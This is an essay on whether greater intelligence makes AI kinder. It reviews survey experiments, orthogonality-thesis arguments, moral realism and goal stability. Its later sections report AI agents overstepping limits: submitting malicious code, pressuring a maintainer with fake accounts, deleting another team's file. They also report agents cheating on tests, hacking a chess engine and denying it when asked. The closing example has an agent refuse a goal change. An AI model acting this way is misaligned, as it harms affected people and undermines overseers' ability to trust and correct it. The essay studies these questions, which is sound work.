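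An argument can also fail as a whole when each of its steps is reasonable. In another of Bourget and Mendelovici's examples, Ariadne learns that Vera got an A+ in Fred's class. She infers that Vera is a good student, and therefore that a certain university will admit her as a graduate student. Then she learns that Fred helps decide admissions there and tends to block his best students. The grade is still evidence that Vera is good, and being good still helps applicants in general, but the grade is no longer evidence that she will get in. Similarly, someone might argue that a very intelligent agent would understand people well, that those who understand people well tend to treat them well, and that the agent would therefore probably treat people well. Both premises could be true without supporting the conclusion if understanding goes with kindness mainly in those who gained their understanding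 by caring about others.

### Reasoning about minds nobody has met

If people should distrust any ability they use on something it did not evolve for, they will have very little left to reason with. Our ancestors had no need to understand atoms or distant galaxies. Srinivasan's handout *Genealogy of Belief* (2015) quotes James Ladyman and Don Ross, who argue on similar grounds against trusting our intuitions in metaphysics. Yudkowsky also reasons about AI with a brain that evolved among humans. The principles that debunkers use can be challenged by their origins too. Srinivasan points out that a philosopher's views on when a belief counts as knowledge may depend on where and when she studied.

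In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova says that arguments of this kind often rely on too strong a principle, that people must give up a belief unless they have independent reason to think it true. People can check their sight against their hearing, but if they have to set aside all their senses at once, they have nothing left to check them with. The principle would therefore discredit all perception, along with the science that the debunker relies on. Vavova prefers a weaker principle, that people must give up a belief if they have good reason to think it mistaken.

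Asking for a reason to trust social cognition on machines is much more limited than asking for a reason to trust perception as a whole. The weaker principle may therefore not protect intuitions about superintelligence, even though nobody has yet shown them to be mistaken. People can compare what they expected an AI system to do with what it did, and they can study how it works. Koon gives the example of someone who learns that a drug has impaired her mathematical reasoning. She should set her mathematical judgements aside while she decides what to do, but she can still rely on what she knows about drugs and human psychology. Similarly, someone who sets aside her social intuitions about machines can still use mathematics, engineering and experimental results.

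Someone who keeps the intuition anyway has to believe that abilities shaped by life among humans happen to be reliable for judging a very different agent. Srinivasan calls this "genealogical luck" and does not think claiming it is absurd. People who grew up after Darwin are lucky compared with William Paley, who died before Darwin was born and believed that living things showed intelligent design. But we have reason to think Paley would have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. Such luck is harder to claim when someone with the opposite intuition has seen the same evidence and is just as sure. Two experts who disagree may also each have an explanation of why the other is wrong.

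Since nobody can yet observe a superintelligent agent, any forecast about one, including one based on goals and means, has to extend what people know about other minds. How much to trust the forecast depends partly on how far it goes beyond tested cases. An intuition that has correctly predicted a series of increasingly capable systems deserves some trust about the next one, just as a scale that has worked on several mountains will probably work on a slightly higher one. But the intuition may not hold for a far more capable system, just as testing the scale on mountains would not show what it would read on the Moon.

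## Why people expect a smarter agent to be kinder

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine studies of whether people expect intelligence to make machines kinder, with about 3,900 participants in the UK. (They give the total as 3,895, but the samples they list add up to 3,913.) They preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. Participants read a short text about AI in general or about an imaginary agent, then answered questions about it, usually on a scale from 1 to 7.

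### OmegaAI and Tom

In Study 1a, 695 people read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some learned that experts had found the agent's intelligence extremely high, and others that it was very low. On average, they rated OmegaAI's morality 2.55 when its intelligence was low and 3.49 when it was high. They rated Tom's morality 4.25 when his intelligence was low and 4.85 when it was high. The rest learned about the agent's morality instead, and they thought a highly moral agent was more intelligent than an immoral one.

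Participants expected a smarter AI to be more moral, but not very moral. They rated even the highly intelligent OmegaAI as less moral than the unintelligent Tom and less moral than an average person.

In Study 1b, 739 people answered questions about an agent that changes. In the versions about intelligence, the agent starts with very little intelligence. Then either Tom takes a newly discovered pill that makes him intelligent "at a super-human level", or a breakthrough in machine learning does the same for OmegaAI. After the boost, OmegaAI's morality rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54, while Tom's rose only from 3.99 to 4.22.

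### Knowing what is right and caring about it

These ratings do not show what participants meant by "moral". They may have meant moral competence, the ability to know, predict and explain what people judge right or wrong. A more intelligent agent could well be better at this, since it takes some intelligence to learn moral norms and foresee who will get hurt. Moral motivation, or caring about acting rightly, is different. Myers and Everett point out that a highly intelligent psychopath may understand the norms quite well and have no desire to follow them.

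The remaining studies therefore measured competence and motivation separately, with three questions each. The questions about competence asked how much the agent knows about moral norms, how well it can predict the good and bad outcomes of its actions, and how well it can explain why an action was right or wrong. The questions about motivation asked how concerned it is to avoid harm, how motivated it is to help others, and how much it cares about fairness. Participants were also told to take "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has. Taken literally, this definition gave them no information about what the agent wants.

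In Study 2a, 353 people read about an agent of high or low intelligence in this sense. High intelligence raised OmegaAI's rating for moral competence from 2.08 to 4.01 and its rating for moral motivation from 2.77 to 4.03. Tom's ratings also rose on both. Myers and Everett measure these effects with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for after setting aside what the other factors explain. The agent's intelligence accounted for half of that variation for moral competence (0.50) and about a sixth for moral motivation (0.16). Intelligence therefore had a much smaller effect on how much people expected the agent to care than on how much they expected it to know. But 0.16 is still large by the usual conventions, and if participants had applied the definition strictly, intelligence would not have affected their ratings of motivation.

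Study 2b gave 362 people the version with the sudden boost:

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | OmegaAI before | OmegaAI after | Tom before | Tom after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 2.22 | 4.73 | 3.22 | 5.63 |
| Moral motivation | 2.76 | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.78 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.48 | 4.52 | 4.29 | 4.48 |
| Danger | 4.68 | 4.31 | 3.33 | 3.87 |

For moral motivation, the effect size (Cohen's d) was 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. Here d is the average change in rating divided by the standard deviation of the changes, a measure of how much they varied between participants. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of participants would have raised their rating of OmegaAI's motivation, and about 71% would have raised their rating of Tom's.

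OmegaAI rose further than Tom because it started lower, but it still ended slightly below him, so its larger gain doesn't mean people expect more kindness from a brilliant machine than from a brilliant man. It may have started lower because people doubt that a weak AI has any motives, good or bad. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) asked participants to rate 14 AIs and 12 other entities. They gave the AIs low to moderate ratings for mental agency, and these ratings correlated with their ratings of moral agency. Greater intelligence might therefore make OmegaAI seem more capable of caring about something. If so, it might also have raised ratings of spite, which Myers and Everett did not ask about. This could explain why OmegaAI gained more than Tom, but not why Tom gained at all, since everyone assumes that a man has motives.

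### More trustworthy and more dangerous

In Study 3, 365 people used sliders from −50 to 50 to rate how much they thought the boost would change each trait, with 0 meaning no change. On average, they expected moral competence to rise by 19 points for both agents, and moral motivation to rise by 14 points for OmegaAI and 12 for Tom. The difference in motivation could easily be due to chance. They also expected OmegaAI to become 18 points more trustworthy and 13 points more dangerous, compared with about 4 points on each for Tom.

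People can consistently expect a smarter agent to be both more likely to be kind and more dangerous. Suppose an increase in intelligence halves the chance that an agent has bad motives, from 20% to 10%, but lets an agent with bad motives do ten times as much harm. The agent is now more trustworthy, but its expected harm is five times as high.

Participants who expected a larger rise in moral motivation tended to expect a larger rise in trustworthiness and a smaller rise in danger. Among participants who expected the same rise in motivation, the ones who predicted more moral competence predicted slightly less trustworthiness. Myers and Everett think these people pictured an agent that learns more about morality without caring more about it. If so, some people without philosophical training draw the distinction that the orthogonality thesis relies on.

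Greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in four of the nine studies, slightly less dangerous in two, and neither in three. People who expect a smarter AI to be kinder are therefore not always less afraid of it.

### How far the ratings reach

The main studies mostly compare a very unintelligent agent with an extremely intelligent one. People who wonder about superintelligence usually start from the systems they know, and one of the four pilot studies is closer to this. In that pilot, OmegaAI begins as a chatbot comparable to ChatGPT and then becomes superintelligent. Its morality rating rose only from 3.22 to 3.46, while its danger rating rose from 4.06 to 4.89. Its trustworthiness rating fell slightly, although Myers and Everett write in their discussion that intelligence raised trustworthiness in all their studies. Trustworthiness did rise in a similar pilot about an autonomous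 agent. Participants had already rated the chatbot's intelligence at 4.92 out of 7, so the boost could not change their view of it as much as in the main studies. Even so, people may expect a superintelligent agent to be kinder than today's chatbots much less strongly than the main results suggest.

The wording may also have encouraged the inference. Participants in Study 1a read that Tom was highly intelligent, then answered a question about what they expected him to be like "given" his high intelligence. Someone who sees no connection between intelligence and morality might feel that the experimenters want one. This objection resembles Westh's complaint about the stories in which God is busy elsewhere. It is weaker for Study 3, where participants who saw no connection could leave the slider in the middle.

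All the participants were in the UK and took part online, and other cultures may connect intelligence and morality differently. The agents were imaginary, so participants never saw one act. Every study measured trustworthiness and danger with one question each, and morality was also measured with one question until Study 2a. The same score might also mean different things for a person and a machine, though participants gave broadly similar answers when they compared each agent with an average person.

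People who said they were familiar with AI drew the inference about as strongly as everyone else. Some of the studies also included a short quiz on AI, but in Study 2b most people got every question right, so the quiz could hardly separate experts from beginners.

### Where the expectation might come from

None of the nine studies varied how human the AI seemed, so they do not test whether anthropomorphism causes the inference. Several other explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

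One reason is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. People who see one good quality in someone tend to rate them highly on others, as when a teacher assumes that a pupil with neat handwriting is also honest. Intelligence is a good quality, so people might assume that an intelligent agent is also kind. They would form this impression whatever the agent's real motives were, so it would not be evidence of kindness.

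Myers and Everett argue that a halo cannot be the whole explanation, because it should have made intelligent agents seem safer and often did not. They also found that raising an agent's morality changed its intelligence rating more than raising its intelligence changed its morality rating. In Study 1b, however, this was true only of Tom. For OmegaAI, the two changes were nearly equal, at 0.99 and 1.11 points. The danger ratings are also weak evidence against a halo, because a halo could make a clever agent seem kinder while its greater power made it seem more dangerous.

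Another explanation is that people infer an agent's intentions from its abilities. According to *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, people first want to know whether a stranger means well, and then whether the stranger can act on those intentions. Psychologists call these two dimensions warmth and competence, and people judge AI agents on both. Many psychologists treat the two as separate, since a person can be kind but incompetent, or capable but selfish. But people who learn about one often draw conclusions about the other. Myers and Everett cite experiments by Stellar and Willer (2018) in which participants thought people who had behaved immorally were less competent, even while saying that moral character should not matter to how well someone does a job. The texts about OmegaAI's intelligence describe its competence but not its intentions, so readers who want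 to know whether it means well may judge that from its competence.

People may expect a smarter agent to be kinder because they think of intelligence as partly social. Someone who understands other people well is often both effective and considerate. This would explain why people make the inference in ordinary life, but it would explain less well why they still make it after reading that intelligence means only achieving one's goals.

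Psychologists have also studied the belief that a person's true self is morally good. People who hold this belief say that a cruel man who reforms has discovered who he really was, while a kind man who turns cruel has lost himself. If they think of OmegaAI in the same way, they may expect intelligence to remove the confusion that hides its goodness. This would explain why they expect better motives as well as more knowledge. If this explanation is right, people should also expect a brilliant but malicious AI to become less malicious as it gets smarter. The nine studies do not test this, because the texts about intelligence did not specify whether OmegaAI had started out good or bad.

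The explanation closest to Yudkowsky's is that people believe intelligence and decency go together in humans and assume the same of machines. This fits the finding that participants drew the same kind of inference about Tom. But a belief about humans should not affect judgments of machines more than judgments of humans, and in Studies 1b and 2b the intelligence boost improved OmegaAI's moral ratings more than Tom's. Myers and Everett suggest that people think humans have moral feelings however clever they are, whereas a machine would have to work out morality by computation. On that view, people are relying on a belief about machines rather than imagining them as human. However, Studies 2a and 3 found no reliable difference between the man and the machine in moral motivation, so there may be little difference to explain. Researchers could test anthropomorphism more directly by giving equally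 intelligent AIs more or less human faces and voices. If anthropomorphism causes the inference, intelligence should improve people's opinion of an AI more when its face and voice are more human.

People might also reason that developers clever enough to build a better AI would take care to make it ethical. Myers and Everett think this explanation fits poorly with texts that mention only a breakthrough in intelligence, and it does not explain the results for Tom. But participants could still have assumed that a company with a superintelligent product had kept working on its safety.

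### People with superhuman minds

An earlier result suggests that greater intelligence does not always make an agent seem kinder. According to Myers and Everett, Koverola and colleagues (2022) found that people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when someone had gained it through neurotechnology, and also saw such a person as less human.

Myers and Everett suggest that altering a human brain seems impure or unnatural to people, while enhancing an AI does not, because an AI is already artificial. Their own studies weaken this explanation, because Tom also becomes superhuman artificially, by taking a pill, and participants thought slightly better of his morals afterwards.

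Tom's very low starting intelligence may affect how people judge him, because the pill may look partly like a treatment. Martín, Rueda and colleagues, in *Normality and the treatment-enhancement distinction*, cite earlier findings that people approve more of helping patients to function normally than of improving healthy people, and disapprove most when the improvement goes beyond anything human. Their own experiments suggest that people object to enhancement partly because they assume it is uncommon. People may therefore think a healthy person does something wrong by buying a superhuman mind that few others can have. That judgement would be about the decision to have the enhancement, and need not reflect what people think intelligence does to someone's motives. OmegaAI made no such decision, since its developers upgraded it.

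## Whether intelligence does bring good motives

Participants in Myers and Everett's studies expected greater intelligence to bring better motives, and they may have been right about OmegaAI, whatever led them to their answers. The main argument against their expectation is the argument for the orthogonality thesis.

### What the thesis claims

Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, where "intelligence" means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent with this skill can compare plans by how well each would achieve a goal, but the comparison doesn't determine which goal to use. A chess program works out where its possible moves lead and picks the move with the best score. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same calculations make it play to lose, and it loses more reliably the further ahead it searches. Bostrom allows a few exceptions.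 A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Someone might object that a clever enough agent would discover that some goals are good and others bad, and would act on this discovery. If David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, this objection fails. Bostrom argues that it can fail even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. The agent might have desires strong enough to outweigh those beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we could call beliefs and desires.

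Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from a fuller kind of rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any he will feel on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and most people would probably agree. But the man could still foresee exactly how much pain he would feel on Tuesday and plan the rest of his week perfectly.

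The orthogonality thesis is only that a highly intelligent agent with bad goals is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, likewise argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then treating hostile AI as likely. Someone can accept that kindness isn't guaranteed and still expect a smarter agent to be kinder, just as they can expect tall parents to have tall children while knowing that some have short ones.

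### An agent that can think about anything

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When they say that a machine could have any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal it has. When they say that it could escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which covers nearly everything people can think about. Müller and Cannon accept both claims but deny that they can be combined into one argument.

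Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. An ordinary Go program is no threat, however well it plays, because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider its wider situation, as a general does when she gives up a battle to win the war, and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can do this would not also realise that winning by bribery is less honourable than winning by superior play, or that some things matter more than Go. They find it arbitrary that those who fear the machine assume it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

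Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence would, for example, make the program less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "matters" means "matters for winning at Go", then it is false that some things matter more than winning, and a clever program will not believe it. If "matters" means something else, such as affecting the amount of suffering in the world, the program can believe that some things matter more than winning and still not care.

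In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung thinks Müller and Cannon misunderstand the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. The thesis allows that a superintelligent agent might answer moral questions better than anyone and write excellent ethics papers, yet have no motivation to act morally. The agent could also examine its own goal and find no reason to change it, since changing it would usually make that goal harder to achieve.

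This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, because the thought that someone might turn the program off is relevant to winning at Go and the thought that bribery is dishonourable is not. But the answer assumes that the agent can be motivated only by what serves its existing goals. Dung makes the conclusion conditional on that assumption, and Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity" in a similar argument. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who relies on moral insight without motivation must show that such insight is possible. Neither side has shown what reflection would do to such an agent.

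People sometimes revise their deepest aims after thinking about them, which seems to favour Müller and Cannon. Dung suggests that a person's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That seems too narrow. A slave trader who becomes an abolitionist keeps those drives, and if an AI's aims could change as much as his while its "drives" stayed the same, that would be enough for Müller and Cannon's argument. Dung also answers that humans and AI systems are very different, which is fair, but it leaves open what AI systems are like.

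### Learning among other people

Railton's *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) gives a reason to expect intelligence and decency to develop together, without claiming that they must. An infant has to learn how the people around her behave, because they are the most important part of her world. To predict them, she has to model what they want and believe, and to see situations from their side as well as her own. She learns whom to trust partly by watching how people treat others. By the age of three or four, children question adults' rules when they think the rules are harmful or unfair.

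Railton thinks children learn all this with little direct instruction, using the same general abilities they use to learn a language or how objects move. If so, it may be hard to remove the moral part without damaging the rest. Railton cites research in which psychopaths tend to do worse at attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including outcomes that are bad for themselves.

Cooperation also makes people cleverer than they could be alone. Railton compares self-driving cars that pool their data with cars that each use their own data to gain an advantage over the others. Skilled manipulators can do well in a trusting community, but he doubts they could build a community that is as good at gaining knowledge. He concludes that people are worth more to a superintelligent machine as partners than as "peons or fodder", and that the machine should be able to recognize this, especially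 if it has developed while working with them.

Dung makes the same reply to Railton as to Müller and Cannon, that understanding morality does not entail caring about it. The reply works less well against Railton because his claim already includes motivation. He describes systems that respond appropriately to moral considerations and can give other people's goals intrinsic weight. He may be wrong that learning tends to produce such systems, but Dung's distinction between understanding and caring does not show that he is.

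The argument about partners seems to me weaker than the one about learning, if "partners" is to include people.

People need one another and cannot create allies who share all their aims. A superintelligent agent could perhaps make many copies of itself, and the copies could share data and keep their word to one another without any regard for humans, much as a gang can divide stolen goods fairly among its members. Railton's argument therefore supports the agent treating others decently only for as long as it needs them.

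### Moral truths that motivate

Häggström raised a more philosophical objection to the orthogonality thesis in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), and returned to it in his reply to Müller and Cannon. It has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know these truths.
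3. Anyone who judges that an act is right is motivated to do it (moral internalism).

Together they imply that a superintelligent agent would be motivated to act rightly. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but would not give it zero probability.

The first and third premises have many defenders. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

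*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* supports the second premise by arguing that intelligence tends to give agents true beliefs, and so should tend to give them true moral beliefs. This is plausible where an agent can discover its errors. A false theory of the weather produces bad forecasts, and a mathematician can refute a false conjecture by deriving a contradiction from it. But a false moral view may lead to neither bad predictions nor contradictions. Parfit's man makes no mistaken predictions about Tuesdays, and his preferences are consistent. Two agents could therefore reason well indefinitely and still hold coherent but opposite moralities.

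Internalists also disagree about how strong the third premise should be. Many claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligent agent might be neither. Some add that a stronger motive can outweigh the moral one, as when a woman judges that she ought to give up meat but still orders steak.

Dung grants the strong version for the sake of argument and still rejects the conclusion. His reply relies on the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well but feels no motivation to follow it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice about right and wrong and is unmoved by it. Internalists usually allow that such a person could exist, but they deny that she is making a genuine moral judgement when she says she ought to keep a promise. She may be using "ought" only to report what other people would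 call right. On this reading, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it does not predict that a machine will acquire better motives as it gets better at ethics. If the machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, a strong internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

Refusing to call the machine superintelligent because it makes no genuine moral judgements would not make it any worse at planning, persuading or building factories. An opponent might refuse on the grounds that the machine does not know that killing is wrong, and that an agent that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task should know something that most children know. But to show that the machine would be safe, the opponent has to show that being good at tasks like planning and persuading brings with it whatever makes a moral judgement genuine,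 and internalism does not show that.

Dung's reply is less effective against Kant, who held, according to Müller and Cannon, that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and better motivation to act on it. This is a claim about how reasoning affects an agent, so it can't be answered by analysing the word "ought". The claim also needs its own defence. The popularity of internalism does not provide one, because an internalist can accept the example of the unmoved professor.

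Even if all three premises were true, the agent might not be kind to people. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the correct morality is to create as much pleasure as possible. Human brains would be an inefficient way of doing that, so a perfectly moral agent would have reason to turn them into something more efficient. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and a hundred billion other galaxies would be used to produce pleasure.

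### Clever people

More intelligent people do tend to behave somewhat better. Criminologists often cite a gap of about eight IQ points between young offenders and other young people, roughly half a standard deviation. The two groups still overlap so much that a randomly chosen offender would score higher than a randomly chosen non-offender about 35 times in 100.

The lower crime rate among more intelligent people need not mean that intelligence makes people care more about others. Children who struggle at school may drift into crime, and people with few qualifications have fewer legal ways to earn money. Foresight also helps people realise that they might go to prison. The first two explanations do not apply to a machine, and the third applies only while someone can punish it.

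The link with generosity also seems to be small. In the Global Preference Survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries, those who rated themselves better at mathematics described themselves as slightly more altruistic, but also as slightly more willing to take revenge.

In a short summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung repeats an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But many of the great scientists were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they did not need unusual moral insight to oppose Hitler. And eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

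In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that reasoning has widened people's moral concern over time. People who have to justify their conduct to others can't just say that it benefits them, because that gives nobody else a reason to accept it. They have to appeal to principles that apply to everyone, and then they find it hard to explain why those principles should stop at their own tribe, nation or species. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which may carry people further than they meant to go. Pinker took up the idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) and suggested that improvements in abstract reasoning during the twentieth century, visible in rising IQ scores, had helped to widen moral concern. The effect of these improvements is hard to separate from that of wealth, literacy and state power, which changed over the same period.

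Pinker also thinks that intelligence supplies no goals of its own, and the two views are compatible. In the same book, he says that reason leads away from violence if the reasoners care about their own welfare and live among others who can affect it. People meet both conditions, but a superintelligent agent might care only about digits of pi and be too powerful for anyone to affect.

### Judgement and conduct in AI models

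More capable AI models do judge moral dilemmas more as people do. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of language models on thousands of dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to kill one group or another. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the victims' ages, how many there were and whether they were crossing the road legally. Takemoto measured how much each factor influenced a model's choices, and then how far the resulting profile was from that of the people who took part in the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million decisions. If D is this distance and S is the model's size, measured by the number of adjustable values in its network, then on average

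D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human profile, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering are also closer, especially the smaller ones.

A model can agree with the average person and still be wrong. The nine factors include social status and physical fitness, and a model gets closer to the human profile by giving these the weight that people give them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, cites findings that models hold such preferences in an exaggerated, almost all-or-nothing form, and that their judgements depend on the language of the question. Takemoto's study measures only moral competence, because the models' answers had no consequences for anyone.

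Capable AI agents behaved badly in a British safety evaluation in July 2026, taking unauthorised actions online, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet the model often said that attacking would be harmful when the institute asked it separately.

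The security company Gray Swan measures conduct more systematically. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

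GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models on the market, but its low cheating rate is weak evidence that intelligence brings good motives. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, and there is no reason to think they are ten or twenty times less intelligent. Reuters also reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. If developers hold back capable models that behave badly, the released models will look better behaved than intelligence alone would make them.

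In an earlier comparison, however, the more capable model cheated more often. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat a chess engine that they could not beat fairly. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs, and its more capable successor o3 hacked it in 88%. Here too the models differed in training as well as in ability, and a more capable model may just find more ways to cheat. Cheating persists among leading models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

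### What intelligence does and what training does

None of these comparisons varies intelligence while holding safety training fixed. Takemoto mostly tested models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, and the larger ones may have had more careful training. Controlling for release date did not change the result, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so training methods had little time to change.

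It is easier to hold a model's intelligence roughly fixed and change something else. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Some agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted, while others saw an empty record of their team's work. On a new problem, 70% of the first group cheated, compared with 32% of the second. Seeing the cheat almost certainly didn't make the first group less intelligent. Training can also change conduct without changing intelligence much. Wang and colleagues corrected a misaligned model with 120 examples of secure code, far too few to have made it much more intelligent.

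These results show that conduct can change a great deal while intelligence stays about the same, but intelligence might still have some effect of its own. Researchers could test this by giving models of several sizes the same further training, rewarding honest work in one version of the experiment and cheating in the other. If intelligence brings good motives, the larger models should be better at resisting the training that rewards cheating. If it only helps models learn whatever developers reward, the larger ones should become more honest in the first version and better at cheating in the second.

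Dung's argument from reinforcement learning suggests the second outcome. Developers can train a system to maximise almost any score, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. But games are narrow, and Dung leaves open whether a superintelligent agent could learn its enormous range of abilities from just any reward. Today's assistants get much of their breadth from human writing, which may also give them human concerns.

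### Applying the debunking test

People would probably expect a smarter machine to be kinder even if greater intelligence had no effect on its motives. They know clever people who are considerate, and Myers and Everett's participants made this inference even when told that intelligence means only the ability to achieve goals. So having the intuition should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether intelligence improves a machine's motives.

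The arguments need a separate check, in which their premises are restated for the agent that only wants digits of pi. If this agent can think about everything else, it could plausibly think about its own goal, though that ability does not give it a motive. It is much less plausible that understanding suffering would make it want to relieve it. Railton's point about partners applies to the agent only while it needs some. The argument from moral realism passes the check because its premises are meant to hold for any agent, however strange. Someone who finds all three convincing has a reason to expect the pi agent to give up its goal, and no experiment on how people picture machines could undermine that reason.

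People who give up the intuition have to rely on other evidence. For current systems, that evidence is how developers trained a model and how the model behaves when it could gain by cheating.

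## Whether an agent's goals would stay fixed or change as people's do

Many people expect an AI to keep the purpose its makers gave it. Many also expect a very intelligent AI to outgrow a silly purpose, as a child outgrows wanting to drive a fire engine. These expectations conflict, but the same person may hold each at different times, depending on whether she is thinking of the AI as a machine or as a mind.

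### Appliances and children

The expectation that an agent's goals would stay fixed matches people's experience of household machines. If a dishwasher stops washing dishes, its owner concludes that it has broken down, not that it has changed its goal. Expecting the same of a superintelligent agent is a form of mechanomorphism. The expectation that its goals would change as people's do matches the experience of growing up. Nearly all adults remember aims that they gave up after more experience and thought, and that now seem childish. People who believe that everyone's true self is good have a further reason to expect such changes to be improvements.

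Adults remember changing a great deal, but they do not expect to change much more. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of whom they recruited through the website of a French television show. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, what 25-year-olds predicted with what 35-year-olds reported about the same decade of life. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated how important things like success, security and pleasure were to them. At every age, they predicted less change than people ten years older reported. The gap was smaller among older people but still present among those over 50.

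The older people might have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check, Quoidbach and colleagues used an American survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity between the two measurements was 0.52. The similarity between people's present personalities and the past ones they reported was 0.51, while for the future ones they predicted it was 0.65. People therefore reported about as much change as the survey had measured, but predicted less. In another study, people offered an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but $80 to see the band they had loved ten years ago.

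Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the research relied on memories rather than data on actual change. The American survey partly addresses this for personality, but there was no such check for values. Berreby reports a statistical objection by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose each of a person's five favourite things has a 30% chance of changing. Her best guess about each is that it will stay the same, yet the chance that all five will is only 17%. Someone who predicts no change in any of them may therefore be reasoning correctly. This objection doesn't apply to a follow-up in which 1,163 people said how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". The gap appeared in that study too.

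Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine wanting different things, and mistake this difficulty for evidence that their wants won't change. Someone who imagines being an AI might make the same mistake about its goals. But SciTechDaily quotes the psychologist Leaf Van Boven as saying that people do not have this illusion about others. It would therefore affect their view of an AI only if they predicted its behaviour by putting themselves in its place. The illusion may have more influence on which values people expect a maturing AI to end up with. If they see their own present values as the end of growing up, they may expect the AI to arrive at the same ones. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by asking people of different ages what a wise machine would care about.

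### A million paperclips

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that an agent would keep its goals stable because it would judge any change to them by the goals it already has. This argument doesn't depend on imagining the agent as an appliance. Suppose an agent wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, and someone offers to make it want stamps instead. It expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only ten thousand paperclips and a million stamps if it accepts. After the change, it would regard this as a great success. But it has to decide before the change, when stamps are worth nothing to it, so it refuses.

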